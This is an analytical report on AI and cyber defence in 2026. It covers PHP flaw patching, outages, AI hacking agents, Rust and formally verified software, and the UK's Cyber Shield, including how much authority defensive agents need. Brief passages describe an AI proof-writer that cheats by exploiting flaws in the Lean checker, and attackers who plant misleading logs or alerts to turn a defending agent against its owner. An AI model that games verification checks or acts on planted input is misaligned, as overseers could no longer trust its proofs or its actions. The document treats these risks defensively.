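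In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to build a working program that exploits flaws in PHP, and reported it on 11 August. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top security priority, but it still took 71 days. Choosing among bad options and coordinating with the many companies that distribute PHP took up the time, so a model that writes patches faster would not have shortened it much.

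The flaw did not stay secret until the patch was released. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and a software distributor released the repaired version early, which let attackers compare it with the old one. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass attempts began shortly after the patch.

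*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) nevertheless concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. An ordinary filter helped protect sites before they had installed the patch. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in the early hours of 21 October Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began blocking requests that matched the attack. AI had been important in discovering how dangerous the flaws were, but this filter worked by rules.

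Installation is the step at which the largest share of machines may fail to get a fix. PHP's developers repaired only versions 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Machines without the patch still have the flaw, and anyone can now read how it works.

### Faster patching and the November 2026 outages

Anthropic repeats the usual advice to install patches sooner, but system administrators often wait because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect, and testing it first takes time. Finding more flaws also means more patches to test. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks in the spring contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

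In November 2026 a run of large outages made this cost a public issue. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer; not "AI / agents" |
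| 13 November | US air traffic, grounded for over four hours | A malfunction in the aviation agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's app store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; patching after the PHP alert, according to the director of national intelligence |

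Only the last outage has been officially linked to flaws that AI helped to find. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems, including the NSA's, unable to "come back up" as expected. The NSA's own account doesn't contradict this, since installing patches is routine maintenance. Microsoft did not say whether its network fix was a security patch. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them.

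In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) favors old systems and years of underinvestment as the explanation. This fits most of the cases better than AI does, though the two can combine, because old, neglected systems are also the most likely to fail when patched in a hurry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports former security officials' warnings that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. No one has published a count of outages per patch, so it is impossible to tell whether the risk rose in November or people only paid more attention to it.

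On the day of the PHP patch, companies and governments deliberately took hundreds of websites offline until they could install it. A day offline is acceptable for a government information page, but a hospital can less easily shut down a system that its wards need for records.

Waiting to install patches has also become more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to an attack. An administrator who spends two weeks testing a patch is therefore exposed to more attackers than before. Besides faster patching, Anthropic's May update recommends basic measures, much like those AISI advised after testing Mythos Preview, because they protect a network even if a patch arrives late.

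### Training AI agents to hack

Glasswing's critics mostly want fewer and better reports. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, published two months before the programme began, gives a reason to think that AI agents able to attack would produce them. The paper argues that a tailored attack used to take a skilled person months, so attackers saved such work for valuable targets and left small or obscure systems alone. AI agents remove the protection this gave those systems, and safeguards on closed models don't restore it while attackers have open-weight ones. Defenders can learn which flaws attackers would use by having an agent try to break in, but not from a tool that only detects suspicious code.

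The paper proposes better tests that cover whole attacks, agents that train by practicing on cyber ranges, and strict containment. Developers would grade each version of an agent by its measured ability and use the grade to decide where it may run. The strongest agents would stay inside audited ranges cut off from the internet. Other agents, trained only to detect and repair, would learn from the results and be released to users.

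The PHP case is good evidence for the central claim. PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but did not finish fixing it until someone demonstrated an attack. A working exploit also shows that a flaw is real, which is the first thing a maintainer needs to know, and could save projects like curl a good deal of reading.

Whether such agents need special training is less clear. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. The paper listed a best score of 28.9 per cent on CyberGym, a test in which models must reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's October post reports over 85 per cent for 2026. Defenders may get capable attacking agents from ordinary progress in AI, even if no one follows the paper's programme.

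An agent that can attack is just as useful to attackers, as the paper largely concedes. It says that keeping such abilities in the hands of responsible researchers would be even harder than developing them, and that training a model to refuse probably would not be enough. It suggests access controls instead, although it argues elsewhere that these fail once models leak or others reproduce them. Containment is also incomplete, because attackers can study the patches and tests that leave the range, even though these are meant to help defenders.

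Whether an agent available to both sides helps them equally depends on how much the defender repairs. Suppose it raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 for both. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the number the attacker can use falls from 25 to 9. If the defender fixes only 12 per cent of the flaws it finds, that number rises from 47 to 80. Mozilla repairs what it finds, so it has good reason to want such an agent even if attackers get it too. An open-source project with one full-time employee would probably be worse off.

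## Memory-safe and verified software: protection that needs no AI once built

Project Glasswing's partners remove flaws one at a time. Developers can also build software in which a whole class of flaw cannot occur. This approach tests premise 2, that only AI of comparable capability can defend against an AI attacker, because even the most capable attacker would have no flaws of that class to find.

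### Memory safety

In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer decides where in memory data goes and when to free the space, and the language mostly doesn't check those decisions. Suppose a hospital's program sets aside space for 100 characters of a patient's name and somebody enters 200. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them well may be able to take over the program. Using memory after the program has freed it can have the same result. Memory errors account for up to 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*.

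A memory-safe language prevents these errors. Before a program runs, Rust, a common replacement for C, rejects code that might use memory after freeing it. Other checks stop the program while it is running if it tries to write past the end of its space. The 200-character name might then crash the hospital's program, but it would not give an attacker control. None of these checks involves AI. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in sections they mark "unsafe", which they need for controlling hardware or calling older C code.

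The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that Google has given priority to memory-safe languages since 2019. Google's figures show that Android, its phone operating system, went from 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in that year to under 50 in 2024, and from 76 to 24 per cent of all its vulnerabilities. In 2025, the latest year with figures, the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

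Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Its paper *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that writing new code safely is enough. Developers keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code, so the number falls each year if new code adds hardly any. The drop from 223 to 50 averages about 26 per cent a year.

This strategy relies on the flaws left in old code being hard to find, but AI makes them easier to find. Mythos Preview, for example, found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists another 85 in a December release. One is an error that can make the decoder for MPEG-2, a 1990s video format, write outside its memory and let an attacker run code without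 the user doing anything.

For new code the evidence is much stronger. Vander Stoep counts one memory-safety flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One flaw is little to base a rate on, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the true rate were five times higher, it would be a thousandth of the old one. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in "unsafe" sections, but those have not undone the benefit. Safety didn't slow the developers down either, since they had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

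### Formal verification

Memory safety removes one class of flaw. Formal verification can remove more, because it is a computer-checked proof that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the code should do. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones a tester tries.

In February 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. It then proved that, in the new version, compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Testing could not establish this, because even a 100-byte file can take more than 10^240 forms.

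### The HACMS helicopter

Before language models could write useful code, DARPA tested formal verification on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 DARPA's red team, a group of professional attackers, hacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

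The researchers first worked on a hobby quadcopter, where an attacker who broke into one piece of software gained access to the whole system. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided its mission computer into partitions. The red team could not break into the new version. Boeing's engineers then did most of the work to apply the same approach to the helicopter.

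The partitions depend on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). Researchers had proved that seL4's 10,000 lines of C meet their specification, and that a partition can never change another's data or gain more authority unless the system's policy allows it. The engineers left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws, but isolated it in its own partition.

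DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and the team failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera's partition, to imitate a partly successful attack, and the team could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team attacked again during a flight with people on board. This time it had all the code and documentation and full administrative rights inside the camera's partition, and the helicopter also carried a virus from an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but never affected the safety of the flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, hackers at the DEF CON conference were later able to break into the quadcopter's camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

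The proofs covered less than these results might suggest:

- Only some of the code had a full proof. The communications and cryptography code was in a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, and the networking code was in ordinary C.
- Nobody had proved the security of the whole system. The link between the proofs about seL4 and the claim that the helicopter was secure remained informal.
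- The proofs left out timing channels, through which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. The researchers also assumed sound cryptography and set radio jamming aside.
- The check on incoming commands stopped only malformed ones, as *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out. An attacker with a stolen key could presumably have sent valid commands.

The red team was also human, and a 2026 frontier model could try many more ideas in six weeks. But it could escape the camera's partition only by finding a gap in the proofs or their assumptions. The case for premise 2 depends on an AI attacker's ability to change methods, which would help here only if one of those methods exploited such a gap.

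### AI at build time and AI at run time

People built the HACMS software, but AI can now do much of this kind of work. Using AI this way does not by itself create defensive reliance, because a program that an AI has translated into Rust keeps its protection when the AI is gone. An AI that watches the hospital's network for intruders protects it only while the AI is running. An AI that helps build software also needs less access than one that monitors a network, since it can work on a copy of the code and a person can decide whether to use the result.

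The best-documented translation of 2026 is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the code is public and many people use it.

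The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved an old error from the Zig version that could have made the program write past the end of a list. The Zig builds for Mac and Linux had no check against this, but the Rust version crashed instead of writing past the end.

Other projects have used AI on smaller pieces of code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes translating giflib, an image library, from C to Rust to remove memory flaws. The Rust version kept the original's speed, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that AI translations still need human oversight. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in software proofs, rewrote some of Linux's C code in Rust and then proved in Lean that the new code was safe on every input. The largest machine-written proofs are in mathematics.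 Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines of Lean, mostly written by AI.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that cost was always the obstacle to proofs, and that AI is removing it. This leaves premise 2 with a weaker form, in which defenders need strong AI to build their software but not to run it. Even the weaker form doesn't always hold. Bun's translation used a frontier model, but the compression proof came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and HACMS used no language models at all.

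Software also keeps changing, so the work of building it never quite ends. Bun's team now runs a tool that searches for bugs around the clock and passes them to Claude, which drafts repairs for people to review. The National Academies include formal verification in a continuous, AI-run defence, and warn that infrastructure without AI-enabled defences will face attacks on a scale people cannot handle. A team that could no longer change its code without AI would depend on it for every new version. If the team lost the AI, updates would stop, but the installed version would remain as safe as before, which would give the team time to find a replacement.

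### What these methods leave open

Old code is the largest gap in this protection. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) lists Linux, Windows, Android and the version-tracking tool Git as projects that are adding Rust but keeping their C. IFP, a US think tank, proposes using AI to secure 100 million lines of critical code. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, the model use would cost about $31 million. But Bun had a test suite with over a million checks to show whether the translation worked, and many old programs have nothing like it. IFP expects human review to be the main delay. A hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business may never get new software.

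A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced its basic file commands with Rust versions and hired the security company Zellic to audit them. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues. Of these, 44 received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Rust's own checks had caught none of the 44, according to Arthur's *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary*. AMD lists one that let users bypass a safeguard in the command that changes who may read or alter files. Others were race conditions, in which a program checks a file and an attacker swaps it before the program uses it. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) explains that Ubuntu kept the old commands for copying, moving and deleting files in its April release because of these race conditions.

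Proofs have the same weakness when the specification is wrong or incomplete. Bowne and Spindler describe how a researcher used Claude to run the verified compression program 105 million times on unusual inputs and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. According to *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), an online discussion of the result, one bug let an attacker make the program fail, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

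Neither method protects against stolen passwords or deceived staff. If an intruder logs in with the hospital clerk's password, even a perfectly verified records server will open the records, because its specification requires it to. The National Academies count social engineering (tricking people into giving access) among the attacks that AI makes faster and cheaper.

Finally, people have to trust whatever wrote the code. In Bun's case, Claude wrote the translation and other copies of Claude reviewed it. The reviewers caught serious errors, but the copies may all overlook the same mistake. This is a risk of common-cause failure, in which several defences fail at once because they share a component, supplier or model. A proof reduces the problem because a separate, much smaller program checks every step, whoever wrote the proof.

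That checker can be wrong too. Release notes from Lean (2026) disclose a flaw, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved. Six days later, Lean (2026) disclosed another. An independent checker did not have this second flaw, but it had a different bug, and a researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit both at once. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used another flaw to get Lean to accept a false proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Honest authors are unlikely to trigger such flaws by accident, so the flaws matter mostly if the AI that writes the proofs is trying to cheat.

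### How much of the threat they remove

The example of a program with 100 flaws gives a rough idea of the benefit for large programs in C. Suppose that 70 of the flaws are memory errors, the top of Arvinte and Cornelius's range, and that translating the program into Rust removes them all. If attacker and defender each find 90 per cent of the remaining 30, and maintainers fix only 12 per cent of what the defender finds, the attacker can still use about 24 flaws. Without the translation, it could use about 80. Maintainers would have to fix 81 per cent of the flaws that the defender finds to get the same result by patching alone. The estimate of 24 is optimistic because translation adds some new flaws, and even 24 may be plenty for an attacker.

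Judging by HACMS, partitions and proofs can block nearly all attacks that exploit software flaws in a small system with a narrow job, such as a helicopter's flight controls. They do much less for an office network, where intruders can log in as employees. Partitions can limit what one account reaches, but a hospital clerk's account needs access to patient records. Even if the hospital rebuilt all its software this way, it would still need a person, a fixed rule or an AI to notice that account searching those records at three in the morning.

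## The UK's Cyber Shield: letting AI agents defend live networks

The UK government wants AI agents to detect and deal with intruders like that one across the country's most important networks. Its programme for this, Cyber Shield, began with a blueprint from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, is developing the programme with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cyber Shield is a stronger example of premise 3, that defensive AI needs wide access and authority, than Project Glasswing was. A model can look for flaws in a copy of the code, but an agent needs permission to change the live network to cut off an intruder.

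### Two kinds of agent and six functions

The plan has "red" agents that probe a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend it in real time. The names come from security exercises in which one human team attacks and another defends. At the hospital, a red agent might find that a clerk's account can open every patient's record. A blue agent might reduce the account's permissions, or cut off an intruder who was already using it.

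Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, set out six functions in July 2026, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes in detail:

1. Reliable and explainable AI: users can trust the agents to make significant changes safely and in real time.
2. Federated agents: agents belonging to different organisations can cooperate over secure links.
3. Vulnerability discovery and mitigation: agents find and deal with flaws on a scale that people could not manage.
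4. Coordinated detection and response: agents in one organisation use what agents elsewhere have learned about an attack.
5. National scanning: agents scan important ranges of internet addresses to measure how exposed the country is.
6. National mitigation: automated workflows block a threat across the country, for example by blocking a web domain known to be malicious.

These functions need very different amounts of authority. Scanning needs hardly any, because it mostly examines systems that any outsider could reach. An agent that repairs flaws and contains intruders needs permission to change an organisation's own systems. National blocking needs the most authority, since one decision affects everybody, but it may need the least AI, because a filter can block known domains from a list.

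Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* says one of the NCSC's aims is for agents to work "under the control and authority of their owners", so the hospital would control the agents on its own network. But Computer Weekly also describes agents that run national operations for the UK, within limits that government bodies or regulators may set. It isn't clear who would prevail if a national operation blocked a service the hospital wanted to keep. CPO Magazine calls the plans rather vague about how the system will work.

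### What existed by late 2026

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced the blueprint in May 2026. GCHQ aimed to have the system operational within five years, protecting energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) describes agents that "detect and flag" threats, which is a much smaller task than responding to them.

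The NCSC's July plan had no dates. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agency will first test the agents with government and critical sectors, then try to move to systems that can scale commercially. Automated scanning of British networks already existed in some form, but fully autonomous repair did not. The NCSC said some functions would need significant research progress. In October it added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

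The best-documented work from 2026 is a pilot by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. One team passed each project through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's findings. Another ran traditional scanners first and gave their output to a model as leads. The model then read the code to determine whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses to get in.

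In a month, the teams made 407 findings across nine government organisations and spent £13,000 on model use, about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them, but others were new and serious. One flaw, in a project supporting a key digital service, let an outsider run code by posting a specially written comment. The departments have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

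The pilot is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but poor evidence for the stricter form of premise 2, that defenders need AI as capable as the attacker's. The organisers concluded that the design around the model mattered more than the choice of model, and that with a good design many near-frontier models scanned code about as well as frontier ones. The agents also didn't need much authority. They read public code, experts checked the important findings, and repairs went through the departments' normal procedures. The next phase will give the agents access to private code, but the plan is still for them to find flaws, not fight intruders.

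### Practitioners' doubts

Computer Weekly collected reactions from four people who work for security companies. They may have their own products in mind, but their doubts match the evidence from Glasswing. Michael Adjej of Illumio thinks old equipment and slow patching will keep defence from running at machine speed, whatever the agents can do. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on a national scanner's findings. The pilot's organisers had the same worry, because their agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them.

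Michael Jepson of CybaVerse objects for a different reason. He thinks Cyber Shield prepares for the wrong attacks. In his company's experience, organisations are exposed through weak passwords, poor monitoring, badly configured systems and patchy use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in). An agent that searches for software flaws would miss many of these. SecurityWeek reports that the NCSC itself said in July that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack carry out a whole intrusion on real systems.

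Events over the summer partly support Jepson. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, usually through basic methods such as using exposed login details. Better password habits would have stopped some of these intrusions. But the cases also show that AI can exploit ordinary carelessness and look for it in far more places than a human intruder could. Pete Luban of AttackIQ takes a middle position, saying that defenders should fix preventable weaknesses first but can't wait for AI attacks to mature before they adapt.

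### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

The most serious doubt comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) gives a full account of the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked by checking whether the exploit ran or the malicious software contacted its operator. An attacking AI agent can therefore try something, see the result and try again without asking anyone. Defenders often have no such signal. If the hospital's agent blocks an address and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

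Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails has usually lost little and can try again. A defender works on the live systems it is trying to protect, so a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a bad rule in a firewall, which filters traffic between networks, can stop a business from operating. Chismon writes that to some board members, a botched defence that takes down the company's systems looks much like an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

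The argument also has an organisational side. Chismon begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server or persuading someone to allow time for patching. An AI product can't approve its own budget. Heaton advises businesses on technology for a living, but the same problem appeared in PHP's 71-day repair, where most of the time went on choices and coordination.

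In the contest between AI teams on Hack The Box, many defending agents repaired a flaw but failed to keep every service running. This supports Chismon's point about signals. An agent can easily check whether a particular flaw is gone, but checking that everything else still works is much harder, and in a real hospital nobody has a complete list of what to check.

However, the asymmetry is much weaker in other kinds of defence. A developer can rerun an exploit against patched code, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Both give defenders a signal as clear as any an attacker gets, before the software goes live. Attackers also lack a clear signal for one important task, staying hidden, because they can't easily tell whether a security team is watching. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra improved at breaking in but hardly at all at evading detection. Chismon's argument applies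 best to changing live systems during an attack, which is the job Cyber Shield's blue agents would do.

If Chismon is right, premise 3 has a different result from the one the four-step argument suggests. AI might need authority over live systems to defend them well, yet still be too unreliable for defenders to grant it. AI systems would then not gain power, and defenders would be exposed unless they had other protection. In the meantime, he advises improving security "the traditional way". His agency is also building Cyber Shield, which is consistent with this advice because he is describing what agents can safely do now and the programme is meant to extend it.

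### Five tests for automating an action

Chismon suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI and judge each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria to three actions, using the ordinary meanings of the words.

| Test | Summarising a threat report | Isolating one laptop | Changing a national firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
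| Reach: how many systems the action affects | None directly | One | Possibly millions |
| Impact: the harm if it is wrong | An analyst is misinformed | One person can't work | Services fail across the country |
| Criticality: how important the affected systems are | Low | Usually low | Some are vital, such as hospitals and banks |
| Predictability: how well people can foresee the effects | Fairly good, since a person reads the result | Good | Poor, since nobody knows everything that uses the blocked traffic |
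| Reversibility: how easily people can undo it | Easy; the analyst can read the original | Easy; reconnect the laptop | The rule is easy to undo, but its effects may not be |

Summarising passes all five tests, and Chismon gives it as an example of a sensible place to start. An agent could reasonably isolate a laptop with a human on the loop, but the national rule needs a human in the loop. National mitigation, the sixth of Cyber Shield's functions, would therefore be one of the last to automate fully, except perhaps for blocking domains that people have already confirmed as malicious.

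One test is not enough for a machine like the hospital's records server. Isolating it affects a single machine, as with the laptop, and an engineer can reconnect it in minutes. But the server is critical, and if a doctor prescribes the wrong drug while a patient's record is unavailable, reconnecting it won't undo the harm.

Small actions also add up. Suppose an agent watches 10,000 laptops and has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly isolating each one on a given day. It will lock out ten people a day on average, which a help desk can manage. But if the same misleading pattern appears on all the laptops at once, the agent may isolate all 10,000. An organisation should therefore apply the tests to everything an agent is permitted to do, as well as to each separate action.

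The five tests are mainly about the harm from acting wrongly, but waiting has a cost too. Let *q* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm that a real intruder does while the agent waits for a person. Acting at once is the cheaper choice, on average, when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200 in lost work and that waiting would let an intruder do £100,000 of damage. The agent should then act if the chance that the alert is genuine is more than about one in 500. If an analyst would respond quickly enough to limit the extra damage to £300, the agent should act only if it is at least 40 per cent sure. For a national rule where a mistake costs £50 million and waiting costs £100 million, the threshold is about 33 per cent.

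The case for automation therefore depends heavily on premise 1, that attacks move faster than people can respond. *L* is large in a 27-second breakout and small in a fifteen-hour attack that an analyst notices early. The formula also assumes that *q* is known, but defenders seldom learn which of their alerts were genuine. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right half the time will act far too often.

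### Slowing attackers down, and turning the agent against its owner

Defenders can also reduce *L* by making the attacker wait. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, has analysed where they can impose such delays. Defenders own the network, so they can decide how fast some things happen on it. For example, a system can limit login attempts, or hold a new administrator's account for several hours before activating it. An AI attacker would have to wait those hours even if it operated a thousand times faster than a person.

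GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete the Zero Energy range. If three necessary steps had each involved a four-hour wait, and the model could do nothing useful while waiting, the attack would have taken about 27 hours. A real attacker would use some of that time to explore other routes, so the added delay would be smaller. But each wait also gives an analyst a chance to notice something odd, such as a request to add an administrator at three in the morning.

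Delays don't slow an attacker who is studying a copy of the software on their own computers, or who is already reading files on a machine they control. Delays also make legitimate users wait. A company can tolerate a four-hour hold on new administrators, but a doctor can't wait that long for a patient's record. Where delay is possible, it weakens the step from premise 1 to premise 2, because it slows the attack to a speed that people can handle, and imposing the delay doesn't require AI.

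Lohn also considers how an attacker might trick a defending agent into causing the disruption. A simple, long-standing example is the account lockout: if a system locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone can lock a user out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. A defending agent with more authority gives attackers more opportunities of this kind. An attacker could stop the hospital from working without breaking into the records server, by making the server look infected so that the agent isolates it. People have less time to spot the trick if the agent acts quickly.

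An AI agent may be easier to deceive than a fixed rule, because it assesses the network partly from logs, messages and other material that outsiders can influence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance written with other agencies, warns of risks that enter through an agent's components, its links to other systems and its downstream use. Cyber Shield would have many such links, because its fourth function would have one organisation's agents act on what another organisation's agents had learned. A false alarm planted at one hospital could therefore lead agents at fifty others to isolate healthy machines.

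Some of the remedies are fixed limits on the agent. The hospital could allow it to isolate no more than five machines an hour, bar it from ever touching the records server, and require evidence from two independent sources before any serious action. An attacker who knows the limits can exploit them, for instance by faking five infections to use up the hour's quota before starting the real attack. Even so, a cap limits the harm the agent can do no matter who is misleading it, and no improvement in the agent's judgement can guarantee that.

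### The timetable and the months of warning

Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. Cyber Shield's five-year target is roughly nine to fifteen times as long. The dates below assume that the lag stays the same and that the programme takes the full five years.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on several ranges | November 2026 |
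| An open-weight model can solve Zero Energy | March to June 2027 |
| End of the period in which the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure | November 2028 |
| Cyber Shield is operational | May 2031 |

The third date comes from the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, which warned in November 2026 that such attacks would come within two years. If both the warning and the timetable are right, critical infrastructure will face these attacks for at least two and a half years before Cyber Shield is complete. By then, a model that can solve Zero Energy will have been available for anyone to download for about four years.

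The comparison shows that Cyber Shield can't be the main defence against models that arrive in 2027, though it is a little unfair to the programme. Five years is the target for the whole system, and parts of it should arrive sooner, since the pilot found hundreds of weaknesses in a month. Nobody promised that AI agents would be ready in time for the next open-weight model, either. Defenders will have to meet the 2027 models with measures they can already take. In its November warning, the NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

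More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, want governments and businesses to move faster. In August 2026 they called for a "global surge" in AI-powered defence during what they described as a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Many of them sell AI-powered defence products. Earlier that month the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security agencies had issued more cautious guidance. Its summary, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), recommends AI for every stage from governance to recovery, but calls human oversight essential and puts security fundamentals first.

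It is hard to tell which advice organisations are following, because there doesn't seem to be an official figure for how many UK organisations let AI respond to attacks without a person's approval. Security companies publish polls, but they have an interest in making adoption look widespread. A useful survey would also have to distinguish AI agents from older automation, such as the antivirus software that many firms have used for decades to quarantine infected files. The nine organisations in the pilot don't count towards such a figure, because they used AI to find flaws and kept people in charge of what followed.

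### Why small organisations come last

Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Underinvesting in security could be a reasonable gamble for such a firm while skilled attackers kept to richer targets. Murphy and Stone argue that this is no longer true because AI makes attacks on small firms cheap enough to be worthwhile. They argue that AI also lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders would no longer be enough.

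Kimi K3.1 Pro's results illustrate the first change. It broke into a test network with baseline security in three of ten attempts, and each successful attempt cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, the attacker spends about $140 per successful intrusion. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that AISI estimates The Last Ones would take. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, the hourly rate is invented, and criminals have other expenses, such as collecting the money. Still, attackers may well find it worth spending $140 to break into a firm that would not have justified $2,000 of an expert's time.

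The same shortages that make these firms vulnerable also make them slow to adopt AI defences. A firm has to pay for the model, connect it to old equipment that may not support it and decide what it may do. It also needs local knowledge to apply Chismon's tests. For example, it has to know whether its backups work to judge whether an action is reversible, and which machine runs the payroll to judge criticality. Adjej expects cost to be a defining problem even for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which are much larger than a typical small business.

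A small firm may also get less safety from the same product. A bank can have an analyst on the loop at three in the morning. A firm of twenty people that buys an agent with authority to respond probably has nobody awake to stop it, so it would have a human on the loop in name only. If it chose an agent that only gives advice, nobody would read the advice until the office opened. When an attack peaks overnight, a small firm might therefore have to either give the agent more authority than a bank would or do without it.

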